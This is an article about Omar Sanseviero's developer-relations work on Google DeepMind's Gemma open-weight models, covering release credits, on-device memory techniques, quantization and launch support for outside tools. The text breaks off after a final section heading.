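# Omar Sanseviero's work on Google DeepMind's Gemma open models

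## Sanseviero's part in the Gemma releases

Gemma is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that anyone can download, run and modify. The first model came out in February 2024. A year later, by Google's count, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 100 million times and made over 60,000 variants (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3*). Omar Sanseviero, an engineer who joined Google from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in December 2024, wrote or co-wrote several of the texts that introduced these models to programmers. He went on to lead Google DeepMind's developer experience team, which helps outsiders build with the company's technology. Several hundred other people also worked on Gemma, so much of what follows distinguishes his work from theirs.

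A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To run the model, a computer turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights, which are then saved as a file. The developer starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them over an enormous amount of text to improve the predictions. Sanseviero and Schmid (2025) explained in *Introducing Gemma 3*, a guide for developers, that the largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 14 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

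Releasing the weights means posting that file for download. Many AI companies instead keep theirs on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Anyone who has the file can run the model offline and alter it, and the company cannot take it back. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team cited the "irreversible nature of weight releases" in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) as a reason for assessing the risks first. A model whose weights are released is usually called "open-weight", whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

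Gemini is Google's stronger model family, and Google does not release its weights. People who download Gemma get a separate model, not Gemini or a trimmed copy of it, but the two families share methods and components. The first Gemma report, *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), is subtitled "Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology". Gemma 4 splits text into tokens the same way Gemini does. The small search model in *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera and colleagues, 2025) learned partly by imitating the outputs of a larger Gemini model, which engineers call distillation. In *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) wrote that Google had engineered the new design partly to improve Gemini Nano, its model for phones.

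Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, to fit it to a task, language or style. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT fine-tuned Gemma to make a Bulgarian-language model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. It cuts the weights of the largest Gemma 4 model from 64 gigabytes to 19.2, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). A runtime is the software that loads the model file and does the arithmetic. Common runtimes are llama.cpp, Ollama, MLX and vLLM, and most people cannot use a model that none of these can load.

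### From Google to Hugging Face and back

Sanseviero started out at Google, interning with Google Cloud and with Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. Sanseviero then joined the Assistant team in Zurich and worked on model deployment and quality, according to AI Engineer's conference speaker profile, *Omar Sanseviero*. Sanseviero also did some product management for Google's TensorFlow Graphics software project and co-founded AI Learners, a Spanish-language community for people studying machine learning.

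Sanseviero next joined Hugging Face, the main site on which developers share models, as a machine-learning engineer. There Sanseviero helped launch Spaces, the site's service for hosting demonstrations, and build the team that works with outside developers, and eventually led platform and community work as "Chief Llama Officer". Hugging Face is one of the places from which people download Gemma, and its Transformers library is one of the tools they use to run it, so Sanseviero had already worked with Google's releases from outside the company before joining Google.

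Sanseviero returned to Google in December 2024. Two developer guides from 2025 give Sanseviero's title as "Member of the Technical Staff", which doesn't describe the work. By 2026, a biography from the RAISE Summit, an AI conference, and Google Cloud's *Omar Sanseviero*, a speaker biography for the company's own events, both described Sanseviero as the lead of developer experience at Google DeepMind. Gemma is only part of that job. Both biographies list it alongside Gemini and the video generator Veo, and the RAISE version adds responsibility for building the Gemini API, through which programs call Gemini, and Google AI Studio, a website for trying the models out. The two biographies share whole phrases, so they probably come from one original that Sanseviero or Google supplied and should not be treated as independent sources.

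### Who does what in a launch

Researchers and engineers design the model, gather the data, run the training and write the technical report. Product managers decide whom the model is for and what should ship when, and they often sign the announcement. A developer relations lead focuses on the programmers who will download the model. The lead asks whether common runtimes can load it on release day and whether there is a guide with working code. The lead also tracks which missing features people keep requesting and works out who inside the company should know.

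The jobs overlap, but the bylines on Google's announcements give a fair idea of how the work is divided. Gonzalez, a product manager, and Shivanna, a principal software engineer, signed the Gemma 3n preview. Later that year, a product manager and a research engineer signed *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, the post on a very small model (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025).

Sanseviero's part is clearest in the release of Gemma 3, for which Google published two texts on the same day, 12 March 2025. Clement Farabet, a vice-president of research, and Tris Warkentin, a director, signed the main announcement. It covers the model's ranking against much larger rivals in human preference tests, its ability to run on a single chip, safety, and cloud credits for academics. Sanseviero and Philipp Schmid, a developer relations engineer, signed the developer guide. It covers how much text each of the four sizes trained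 on, the four methods that shaped the model's answers after the main training, and how the model takes in images. Sanseviero and Schmid also noted that Gemma 3 keeps the dialogue format of Gemma 2, so programs that send the model only text need no changes. For someone who maintains a chat application, that may be the most useful detail in either text. They presented longer inputs and image understanding as the features that users had requested most often.

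So it is true that Farabet and Warkentin announced Gemma 3, and it is also true that Sanseviero signed a launch text for it.

### The releases in order

Sanseviero was working for Hugging Face, not Google, when the first Gemma, the first PaliGemma (a version that also takes images) and Gemma 2 came out. Google announced PaliGemma in May 2024 in *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit*. Gemma 2 was still in training then, and Hugging Face appeared in the post as an outside partner.

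Gemma 2 followed on 27 June 2024. Hugging Face published "Welcome Gemma 2" the same day, written by six of its staff, including Sanseviero. Schmid, who was listed first, later introduced Gemma 3 with Sanseviero when both were at Google. Such posts help readers start using a model. For example, a companion post on a smaller model, *Google releases Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope*, gives the number format to use, the version of the Transformers library to install, and a few lines of code that load the model. Google's own report, *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), does not list Sanseviero, who was then at Hugging Face, among its contributors.

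PaliGemma 2 could be mistaken for Sanseviero's work because it appeared in December 2024, in his first week at Google. Steiner, Pinto and colleagues' *PaliGemma 2* (2024) lists eighteen authors, and Sanseviero is not among them. The timing alone would almost rule out his involvement, because a model takes months to train and test.

Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops, followed Gemma 3. Gonzalez and Shivanna previewed it on 20 May 2025, and on 26 June Google released the full version with a second developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025). Ian Ballantyne was a senior developer relations engineer. The guide explains the model's design and promises a report on the image component soon. As is usual in corporate blog posts, "we" in the guide means Google rather than the two signers, and the research it describes was done by several teams.

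The press had few other sources. Campus Technology's *Google Launches Lightweight Gemma 3n, Expanding Edge AI Efforts* (2025) quotes the pair on unlocking "the full power of a mobile-first architecture", in slightly different words from the guide's. It correctly describes them as developer relations engineers and attributes the launch to Google DeepMind.

Several of the later releases were mainly other people's work. Lacombe and Kenealy presented Gemma 3 270M in August 2025. TranslateGemma, a set of translation models that Google fine-tuned from Gemma 3, followed in January 2026, and the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) is by the Google Translate Research Team. EmbeddingGemma, from September 2025, turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which is useful for search. Sanseviero's part in it is less clear, because the conference profile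 lists him as a contributor without describing the contribution.

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. Sanseviero explained its smaller models in a keynote at the AI Engineer Europe conference, particularly how a phone or laptop can keep part of the model outside the fast memory of its graphics chip. A 12-billion-parameter model followed in June, with another developer guide, Google's *Gemma 4 12B*, which covers running the model offline on Apple computers, among other topics. The technical report for the whole generation came out in July. In October, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), which Sanseviero co-authored, presented a successor to EmbeddingGemma that also handles images, sound and video.

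| Date | Release | Sanseviero's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemma | At Hugging Face |
| May 2024 | PaliGemma | At Hugging Face |
| 27 June 2024 | Gemma 2 | Co-author of Hugging Face's "Welcome Gemma 2" |
| December 2024 | PaliGemma 2 | First week at Google; not an author of the paper |
| 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 | Signed the developer guide with Schmid; "Support" in the technical report |
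| 26 June 2025 | Gemma 3n | Signed the developer guide with Ballantyne |
| 14 August 2025 | Gemma 3 270M | No signature; Lacombe and Kenealy signed the announcement |
| September 2025 | EmbeddingGemma | Contributor, according to AI Engineer; task unknown |
| January 2026 | TranslateGemma | No individual credit; report by the Google Translate Research Team |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 | "Core contributor" in the technical report of July; conference keynote |
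| June 2026 | Gemma 4 12B | Same credit, since the July report covers this model too |
| October 2026 | EmbeddingGemma 2 | Thirteenth of 77 authors |

### How far the credits go

The two technical reports give Sanseviero different labels. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists Sanseviero under "Support", in a group of thirteen. The group also includes Warkentin, the director who co-signed the announcement, and Gonzalez, the product manager, so the label does not seem to indicate low rank. Farabet is under "Sponsors", alongside the head of the laboratory, Demis Hassabis. Ballantyne and Schmid, whose work was closest to Sanseviero's, are in the long alphabetical list of contributors. "Support" seems to mark people who helped release the model but did not build it, though the Gemma Team did not define the label.

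Sixteen months later Sanseviero was listed as a "core contributor" to Gemma 4. This may not be the promotion into the research team that it looks like, because the Gemma Team had changed its categories. The support group is gone, and everyone is now in one of two alphabetical lists, without roles. The core list has about 75 names, including people who trained the models but also Farabet, Ballantyne and the product manager Lacombe.

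Still, the new label is meaningful. Of the old support group, Sanseviero, Victor Cotruta and Gus Martins went into the core list, while Warkentin and three others went into the second list, which also includes Hassabis. Somebody judged that Sanseviero's part in Gemma 4 was central. The lists don't show whether that part had grown since Gemma 3 or the team had come to value launch work more, nor do they support the idea that Sanseviero designed or trained the model.

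EmbeddingGemma 2 lists Sanseviero thirteenth of 77 authors, which is similarly hard to interpret. The list is not alphabetical, so his position could mean that he did a fairly large share of the work. It could also reflect how the team grouped its people, since Ballantyne is two places after him. His position is weak evidence that he did any particular task.

The signed guides, the Hugging Face post and the talks are better evidence of what Sanseviero did. Most of the texts have two or more authors, and individual passages aren't credited. But they show that from June 2024 onwards, under two employers, Sanseviero was consistently explaining new models to the people who have to get them running.

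Sanseviero announced a sabbatical on 19 November 2026 and began it the next day, a little under two years after returning to Google.

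## Making a model fit on a phone

Memory is the first limit on any model that runs on a phone. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and quantization to 4 bits reduces that to half a byte. E4B, the larger of the two Gemma 3n models, has 8 billion parameters, so its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

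Sanseviero and Ballantyne wrote in their June 2025 guide that E4B can run in as little as 3 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller E2B, which has 5 billion parameters, in as little as 2. Neither model's full set of parameters would fit in that much memory, even at 4 bits each. The figures make more sense if they count only the "effective" parameters (the "E" in the names), which must sit in accelerator memory, the fast but limited memory of the graphics or AI chip.

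| Model | Parameters counted | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Minimum in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | All 5 billion | 10 GB | 2.5 GB | 2 GB |
| E2B | About 2 billion effective | 4 GB | 1 GB | 2 GB |
| E4B | All 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 3 GB |
| E4B | About 4 billion effective | 8 GB | 2 GB | 3 GB |

For both models, the guide's minimum is about a gigabyte more than the effective weights take up at 4 bits. The extra gigabyte presumably holds the image and audio components, the running software and the model's record of the conversation. Sanseviero and Ballantyne did not give the precision behind their figures, but it must have been close to 4 bits, because at 8 bits the effective weights of E4B alone would take up 4 gigabytes, more than the guide's minimum.

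A minimum like this is optimistic for a real app, which shares the phone's memory with other software. In *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile app, the developers offered the newer Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.6-gigabyte file, only on phones with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. They put the memory requirement for E4B at 12 gigabytes and never downloaded that model because they judged it too large. Users whose phones had less than 8 gigabytes got a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

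### Lookup tables outside the fast memory

The gap between total and effective parameters comes from a technique called per-layer embeddings. Every language model begins by looking up each token in a table of its vocabulary, which gives a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the token in later calculations. An ordinary model does this once, before its first layer. Gemma 3n also has a smaller embedding of every token for each layer.

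Gemma 4 uses the technique too. According to the newsletter Turing Post, the computer fetches a token's rows for all the layers together. At each layer, a small gate controls how much of the row gets through. A multiplication then converts the result to the width of the model's internal representation, and the layer combines it with that representation.

The saving is possible because a lookup takes so little work. The chip multiplies by the core weights for every token, so they must all be in its scarce memory. It needs only one row per token from each per-layer table, so the rest can stay in the phone's ordinary memory, which the main processor controls. LiteRT-LM, one of Google's runtimes, can even leave the tables in storage. E4B gains about 4 billion parameters this way without using more of the scarce memory.

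The naming still confuses people, including the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who in *Gemma 4* quoted Google's explanation of the "E" and added, "I don't entirely understand that". His copy of the "2B" model was a 4.41-gigabyte download, because the tables have to be downloaded with the rest of the model.

The saving also depends on the runtime. llama.cpp, for example, has an option to keep the tables on the main processor. Software that puts the whole model on the graphics card loses the benefit. This seems to have happened in *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026), a study of AI-written questions for surveys that people answer during daily life. On a desktop graphics card, Gemma 4 E2B took up 10.1 gigabytes, almost exactly what its 5.1 billion parameters should take at two bytes each. That was more than Qwen3.5-4B (9.5) or Gemma 3 4B (8.9).

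Researchers have since found that the tables can be much smaller. *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (2026) reports shrinking Gemma 4 E2B's tables about a hundredfold while keeping over 90% of the model's performance by the paper's overall measure. On school mathematics problems, the model's score fell from 88.1 to 84.2 with the paper's main method, compared with 42.5 for a standard compression method at the same ratio. The main method lost more on graduate-level science questions, where the score fell from 41.8 to 30.7.

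### A smaller model inside the larger one

Gemma 3n also has a nested design called MatFormer, named after Russian matryoshka dolls. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which expands a token's representation into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it again. The longer list has 16,384 entries in E4B and 8,192 in E2B. Google trained the large model and the smaller one inside it at the same time, using shared weights, so the smaller one still works when it is extracted. An ordinary model would usually break if its layers lost half their width.

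Developers can download E2B, which Google has already extracted and which runs up to twice as fast as E4B. They can also make a model sized between the two by setting the width of each layer from 8,192 to 16,384 and leaving out some layers. Google calls this method Mix-n-Match. It released a tool, MatFormer Lab, with settings that had produced good scores on tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

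E2B is the sensible choice for most apps because it needs no cutting and has already been tested. A custom size is worth the trouble mainly when a developer knows the target device and E2B would leave much of that device's memory unused.

MatFormer could in principle be more useful on a phone by switching between the two sizes while running, for instance when the phone is busy with something else. Sanseviero and Ballantyne presented this as a future possibility and said the launch software did not include it. The Decoder's *Google launches Gemma 3n, a multimodal AI model* also reported it as a plan. The plan may not have progressed much since then, as Google's overview of Gemma 4 lists E2B and E4B as separate sizes and mentions neither nesting nor switching.

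### Reading the prompt and listening

Before a model can write its first word, it has to process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate whether the token is relevant to other tokens. If it is, they receive the information in its value. The computer stores the keys and values in a cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new word.

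In Gemma 3n, the top layers reuse the keys and values of a middle layer instead of computing their own. By Google's measurements, this makes prefill about twice as fast as in Gemma 3 4B. Answers therefore start sooner, which matters most with long inputs such as audio and video. The figure does not cover how fast the model generates the rest of the answer.

The cache also takes up memory, and it grows with the conversation. Gemma 4 limits this growth partly by restricting most layers to recent text. Turing Post explains that in E2B, four of every five layers use only the latest 512 tokens, and the fifth uses the full text.

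Gemma 3n processes sound with a separate component, an audio encoder, which produces one token for every 160 milliseconds. A 30-second clip becomes about 188 tokens, no more than a paragraph or two of text. At launch, clips were limited to 30 seconds. Sanseviero and Ballantyne wrote that the encoder could handle audio of any length after more training, and that software for long, fast streaming would follow. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) lists llama.cpp as supporting only text, so developers using it could not use the audio on the first day.

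The audio encoder shrank from 390 megabytes to 87 in Gemma 4, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Part of the reduction came from storing its weights at 2, 4 or 8 bits, depending on the layer.

### Training a model to withstand rounding

Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so quantizing a model to four bits means rounding billions of weights quite roughly, which can noticeably degrade the model. The Decoder reported that Willison, in a quick test of Gemma 3n, found significant differences between versions compressed to different degrees.

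Quantization-aware training reduces the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so the weights settle at values that still give good predictions after rounding. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) describes how Google did this for Gemma 3. The company trained the finished model for about 5,000 more steps to match the next-token probabilities of the original, unrounded model. This made the loss in prediction quality from 4-bit rounding 54% smaller.

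| Gemma 3 model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 27B | 54 GB | 14.1 GB |
| 12B | 24 GB | 6.6 GB |
| 4B | 8 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 1B | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |

The weights of the largest Gemma 3 model now take up 14.1 gigabytes, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, whereas it previously needed a data-centre chip. The 12B model fits on an 8-gigabyte laptop card, but with little room to spare, because the cache needs memory in addition to the weights.

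Sanseviero announced that quantization-aware versions of Gemma 4 were coming, and Google released them in June 2026. E2B and E4B came in a format for phones as well as the usual 4-bit format. According to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, the phone format stores some of the parts that generate tokens at 2 bits and keeps the core reasoning layers at higher precision. It also fixes in advance the scales used to rescale the numbers that pass between layers, so the phone doesn't have to calculate them.

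According to Google, E2B needs 11.4 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, 2.9 at 4 bits and 1.1 in the phone format. This falls to 0.84 for a text-only app. That figure is so low because it excludes the per-layer tables.

Google simulated the rounding during fine-tuning for the first EmbeddingGemma. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues moved this step to a separate final stage of training for EmbeddingGemma 2, using the unrounded model as the teacher. On a Pixel 11 Pro phone, the rounded model needs at most 191 megabytes of memory for text, or 567 with the image and audio parts also loaded.

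### The smallest Gemma

Gemma 3 270M has 270 million parameters, of which 170 million are embeddings and only 100 million are in the layers that do the processing. The embeddings take up so much of the model because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, each with its own embedding. Lacombe and Kenealy argued that this large vocabulary makes the model a good base for fine-tuning, since it already includes tokens for rare and specialized terms. In Google's internal tests, 25 conversations on a Pixel 9 Pro used 0.75% of the battery.

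They intended it for narrow, repetitive jobs such as sorting messages or pulling names out of documents, and did not recommend it for complex conversation. Willison found that it could name the capital of France, but in about a dozen attempts at drawing a pelican on a bicycle, it never produced more than a blank square.

Sanseviero promoted the model on X, writing that it could run "in your toaster", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Yvinec and Culliton had made nearly the same joke about the small Gemma 3 models in April.

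Fifteen months later Sanseviero reported running the model inside an office printer. *谷歌工程师在激光打印机上运行Gemma 3 AI模型*, a short item on the Chinese technology site DoNews, dates this to 17 November 2026, three days before the sabbatical began. The unmodified Ricoh laser printer did the calculations through its interpreter for PostScript, a language for describing printed pages that is also a full programming language. It took 184 seconds to process the prompt, "Read the fine", and about a minute to generate each token.

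DoNews labels the item as machine-generated, so its details need some caution. It also gives 0.1 seconds for decoding a token, which is hard to reconcile with a minute per token unless it refers only to turning the chosen token back into letters. The memory figure is more plausible than it looks. The model's weights would fill about 135 megabytes at 4 bits, and the item gives a peak of 14.1, but the program loaded layers as it needed them, so the printer never had to hold the whole model at once. Like per-layer embeddings, this keeps weights in more plentiful storage until the calculation needs them, but here it made the model extremely slow.

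### Coding in airplane mode

Sanseviero showed what more suitable hardware can do in the April 2026 keynote, a week after the release of Gemma 4. AI Engineer's write-up of the talk, *Gemma, DeepMind's Family of Open Models* (2026), describes the demonstrations. On one Android phone, an agent (a model that chooses and takes actions) picked a piano-playing skill from a list and played. Another phone generated code in airplane mode, so it can't have relied on a server. On a laptop, ten copies of Gemma ran at once through llama.cpp, each drawing a different picture in code, at about 100 tokens per second.

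The figure of 100 tokens per second is hard to use because Sanseviero did not identify the laptop, the Gemma model or the precision, or say whether it was the speed of each copy or of all ten together. A copy would finish a drawing of 1,000 tokens in ten seconds if it ran at 100 tokens per second, but would take a minute and forty seconds if the ten copies shared that speed equally.

The lower speed is more likely, judging by *SiliconBench* (2026), a set of speed tests on Apple computers. With the fastest software tested, an Apple M5 Pro ran Gemma 4 E4B at 152 tokens per second across 16 simultaneous chats, or 9.5 for each. The total was 6.3 times the speed with a single chat. Much of the time spent generating text is used to move the weights from memory to the processor, and several chats can share each transfer. Sanseviero's ten copies would need 1,000 tokens per second in total to reach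 100 each. A smaller model at 4 bits would run faster than E4B at 16 bits, but probably not enough to reach that total.

Sanseviero gave several reasons for running a model locally. A bank or a law firm may need to keep documents on its own machines. People on the subway or a plane may have no internet connection. A browser extension could use a model on the same computer to interpret what is on the screen. Developers can also control where the model runs and how they adapt it. But Sanseviero advised those who need the highest capability to use Gemini or another model that runs on a company's servers.

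### How good the small models are

Willison tests models by having them draw a pelican on a bicycle, which gives a quick sense of how size affects their output. Gemma 4 E2B drew two blue circles and a mess of orange and yellow. E4B drew wheels joined by something like a surfboard, with a vague bird floating above. The 26-billion-parameter model drew a recognizable pelican on a slightly crooked bicycle.

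On the model card, Google DeepMind reports that the small E4B model scores 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 67.6% for Gemma 3 27B, a far larger model from the year before. E2B, the other small model, scores 60.0%. Both score much higher than Gemma 3 27B on a 2026 mathematics competition. However, the Gemma 3 results are without "thinking", the step-by-step reasoning that Gemma 4 can do before it answers, and this probably accounts for part of the gain in mathematics.

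Comparisons between Gemma and Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, need independent tests. Raschka pointed out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that the published scores for the two families come from their own makers and allow only a rough comparison.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models predict text by how far they could compress it, and lower scores are better. Gemma 4 E2B averaged 7.49, between Qwen3.5-4B at 6.98 and Qwen3.5-2B at 7.75. That is good for its roughly 2 billion effective parameters but weak for its total of 5.1 billion. Even the older Gemma 3 4B did better, at 7.22. The test uses base models, so it would not show any improvement from Google's later training in conversation and reasoning.

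*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which tested how well models check biomedical claims, found a smaller gap between the families. With retrieved evidence, worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step, E2B, E4B and the two Qwen3.5 models of similar size all scored between 0.365 and 0.368 on one measure. On the other, Qwen3.5-2B scored highest at 0.437 and E2B came second at 0.421, each beating the larger model from its own family.

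In the survey study that ran the models on a desktop graphics card, E2B used more memory than Qwen3.5-4B and was slower, taking 23.2 seconds per case against 18.8. Each model had only one run, and Qwen was missing a component that might have made it even faster. Based on these tests, Qwen3.5-4B is the better choice for a desktop computer with memory to spare. E2B makes most sense on a phone, with a runtime that keeps its tables out of the fast memory.

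## Launching with outside developers and supporting their fine-tunes

In December 2024, within weeks of joining Google, Sanseviero asked users of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models at home, what they wanted from the next Gemma. Sanseviero posted the question under the username hackerllama, in a thread called "Open models wishlist".

Many people who replied asked for a model that was better at languages other than English and had some knowledge of the cultures behind them. Others wanted fiction with fewer stock phrases, less filtering, or a model that could tell when nobody in a group conversation was addressing it and stay quiet. Google's later releases met some of the requests that are easy to check.

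| Request | What followed |
|---|---|
| More languages | About 140 in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, though not equally well |
| Inputs of up to 1 million tokens | 128,000 in Gemma 3, then 256,000 in the larger Gemma 4 models |
| A model that fits a 24-gigabyte graphics card | Gemma 3 27B, after quantization |
| Models for particular fields | MedGemma and TranslateGemma, among others |
| Reliable use of outside tools | Through prompting in Gemma 3; a stated purpose of Gemma 4 |
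| Sound as output | Not met: Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 can take in sound but answer in text |

The request for a million-token context window is still open. In July 2026, a user on Google's developer forum praised Gemma at length in *Gemma > gemini?* and named its shorter context window as the only drawback.

The thread probably had little effect on the design of Gemma 3, which came out only three months later. Sanseviero and Schmid presented longer inputs and image understanding as popular requests, but Google must have decided on both well before the thread. Three months was long enough, however, to act on requests about the release itself.

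One commenter described what usually happened when a new model came out. People immediately asked for a GGUF file, the format that llama.cpp and several other runtimes load, but either none existed or the runtime had a bug in how it split text into tokens. By the time the overworked volunteers behind llama.cpp fixed the problem a few weeks later, many people had lost interest and moved on to another model. The commenter suggested that Google assign someone for a day or two to write and test support for the model before release. Others wanted Google to put less effort into gemma.cpp, its own runtime, and more into the runtimes people already used.

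### Preparing the tools before release

A runtime needs both the weights file and code that carries out the model's calculations in the right order, so a new design requires new code. Gemma 3n, for example, came with per-layer embeddings and new components for images and sound. Hugging Face added the model to its Transformers library and the image component to timm, its library of vision models, and these versions served as the reference for other tools. For the code to be ready on release day, some outside engineers must have had the model before the public did.

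Sanseviero's rule for this work is "Don't compete with your own community". According to AI Engineer, Sanseviero gave the example in the April 2026 keynote that a developer who fine-tunes models with Hugging Face's Transformers should be able to use it for Gemma too, without switching to Keras, a library that came out of Google. Google's Android Studio, a program for writing Android apps, follows the same approach. Its coding assistant can work offline with a copy of Gemma that the developer runs through llama.cpp, Ollama or vLLM.

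The rule benefits Google by getting its model into tools that already have large audiences. It also makes Google depend on projects it does not control, whose maintainers have other models to support.

For Gemma 3n, Sanseviero and Ballantyne thanked thirteen outside organisations and projects. These included Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on personal computers; vLLM and SGLang, which serve many users at once; Unsloth and Axolotl, which are for fine-tuning; and the chip makers AMD and NVIDIA. Sanseviero's post about Gemma 4 named partners including Cloudflare, which runs models on its own network. Latent Space's *Gemma 4 crosses 2 million downloads* (2026) took that post as a reminder that an open model's success increasingly depends on support arriving everywhere at once.

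Without early work with outside developers, good support for a new model can be slow to arrive. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, written by a developer of the open model Olmo Hybrid, describes the tools for some recent models as very rough at release. Qwen 3.5 was only starting to work well in the open-source tools for reinforcement-learning research a month and a half after it came out, partly because it mixes different types of layers, which makes it harder to support. A company can therefore help by choosing a design that existing tools can handle, as well as by sending engineers to help the tools' maintainers.

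The weights, guides and working examples should appear together on release day. Google published the Gemma 3n guide on the same day as Hugging Face's post, which had code for running the model in several tools. Hugging Face also published a notebook (a document with code that readers can run in a browser) for fine-tuning the model on a free Google Colab machine, and another for fine-tuning it on audio. Google offered $150,000 in prizes in a competition for products built with the model.

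Some guides appeared on partners' sites. Docker, whose software packages programs so they run the same way on different computers, published Sanseviero's guide to running Gemma 3 with its tools. Sanseviero's author page on Docker's site also lists articles about Docker's partnership with Hugging Face, so Sanseviero seems to have kept working with Docker after moving from Hugging Face to Google.

### How a launch goes wrong

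Although the Gemma 3 launch was well prepared, some tools did not support all of the model's features at first. An Ollama developer said that Ollama could not yet handle several images at once, or the method Gemma uses to examine a large image in pieces. A reply on Google's developer forum explained that the team was still adding image and video input for Gemma 3 to Google's own AI Studio, though people running the model on their own computers could already use both.

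Willison called the Gemma 3n launch "the most comprehensive day one launch I've seen for any model", but not every partner's tool could handle images and audio. llama.cpp supported only text at first, and Willison found that the Ollama version did not seem to accept images or audio either. The version for MLX, a runtime for Apple computers, handled both, and correctly transcribed a recorded request for a joke about a pelican. A developer who read only the announcement could easily have chosen Ollama for an app that needed audio input.

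Willison also noticed that two copies of the larger Gemma 3n model drew very different pelicans. The 7.5-gigabyte copy in Ollama produced something like a grey pig above a rail cart. The 15.7-gigabyte copy in MLX drew a recognizable white pelican on a wobbly bicycle. Willison suggested that compression explained the difference. That is possible, but one drawing from each copy isn't enough to confirm it, and the runtimes also differed. At least the MLX copy picked its tokens partly at random, so a second drawing from the same file might also have looked quite different. Still, a user's bad first result may come from the particular file or runtime and not from the model.

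With Gemma 4, the problems were in the model's output. A Reddit user running a 4-bit copy of the 26-billion-parameter model in a test version of LM Studio reported random typos and a failure to mark where the model's reasoning ended. Another user planned to keep using a Qwen model for programming until someone fixed the problems with Gemma. The commenter on the wishlist thread had described a similar situation, though Gemma 4 at least ran on the first day.

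Examples also stop working as the software around them changes. A commenter on Hugging Face's Gemma 3n post reported that the fine-tuning notebook halted because the training library no longer recognized the model as accepting images. Supporting a launch therefore includes maintaining the examples afterward, which is much less visible work.

Google followed up on Gemma 3 in April 2025 with quantized versions, released in partnership with Ollama, LM Studio, MLX and llama.cpp. Willison (2025) wished more AI labs would do the same, but noted that Ollama's menu hid the new files behind a "View all" option. The largest was an 18-gigabyte download, about 4 gigabytes more than the size Google gave for the weights.

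### What people do with the weights

Many people who fine-tune Gemma leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes far less memory. Sanseviero said in the keynote that a developer might fine-tune to get a different conversational style, or a model that only makes predictions and doesn't hold conversations.

Google designed PaliGemma 2 mainly as a starting point for fine-tuning. It combines an image encoder with a Gemma 2 language model. Google released nine models, covering every combination of three sizes (3, 10 and 28 billion parameters) and three image resolutions (224, 448 and 896 pixels square). Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of image tokens, from 256 to 1,024 and then to 4,096, so higher-resolution images take much more computation.

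Steiner, Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned the models on more than 30 tasks, including reading sheet music, recognizing drawings of molecules and writing reports on chest X-rays. Higher image resolution helped most with text in documents and charts, while a larger language model helped more with questions that required reasoning about a picture. Going from 10 to 28 billion parameters often added little, so someone with a document-reading task and limited compute would do better to increase the resolution.

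Google also makes its own fine-tunes of Gemma for particular fields. Google DeepMind calls them "official variants", and they include MedGemma, for medical text and images, and ShieldGemma 2, a safety classifier. Google also made TranslateGemma. Outside developers can fine-tune these models further. For example, a hospital could train MedGemma on the type of scan it uses most.

The Institute of Science Tokyo made Japanese versions of Gemma, and AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts open models, including Gemma, to Southeast Asian languages. Such groups have data and local knowledge that Google may lack. They also benefit from the vocabulary Gemma shares with Gemini, which Google designed for many languages. If a vocabulary splits a language's words into many small fragments, each sentence takes more tokens, and training and running the model require more computation. Sanseviero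 gave Quechua, spoken in Peru, as an example of a language for which developers could bring their own data.

Google calls all these models, and the people who make and use them, the Gemmaverse. It covers very different levels of involvement. Google worked with Georgia Tech and the Wild Dolphin Project on DolphinGemma, which predicts the next sounds in a sequence of dolphin calls. India's National Health Authority put Gemma 4 into its health app, Aarogya Setu 2.0, to turn medical reports into a standard digital format. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) described this as "Empowering 100 million citizens", but the 100 million are downloads of the app on Android. It is unknown how many people have had Gemma process a report.

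### A cancer hypothesis from a fine-tune

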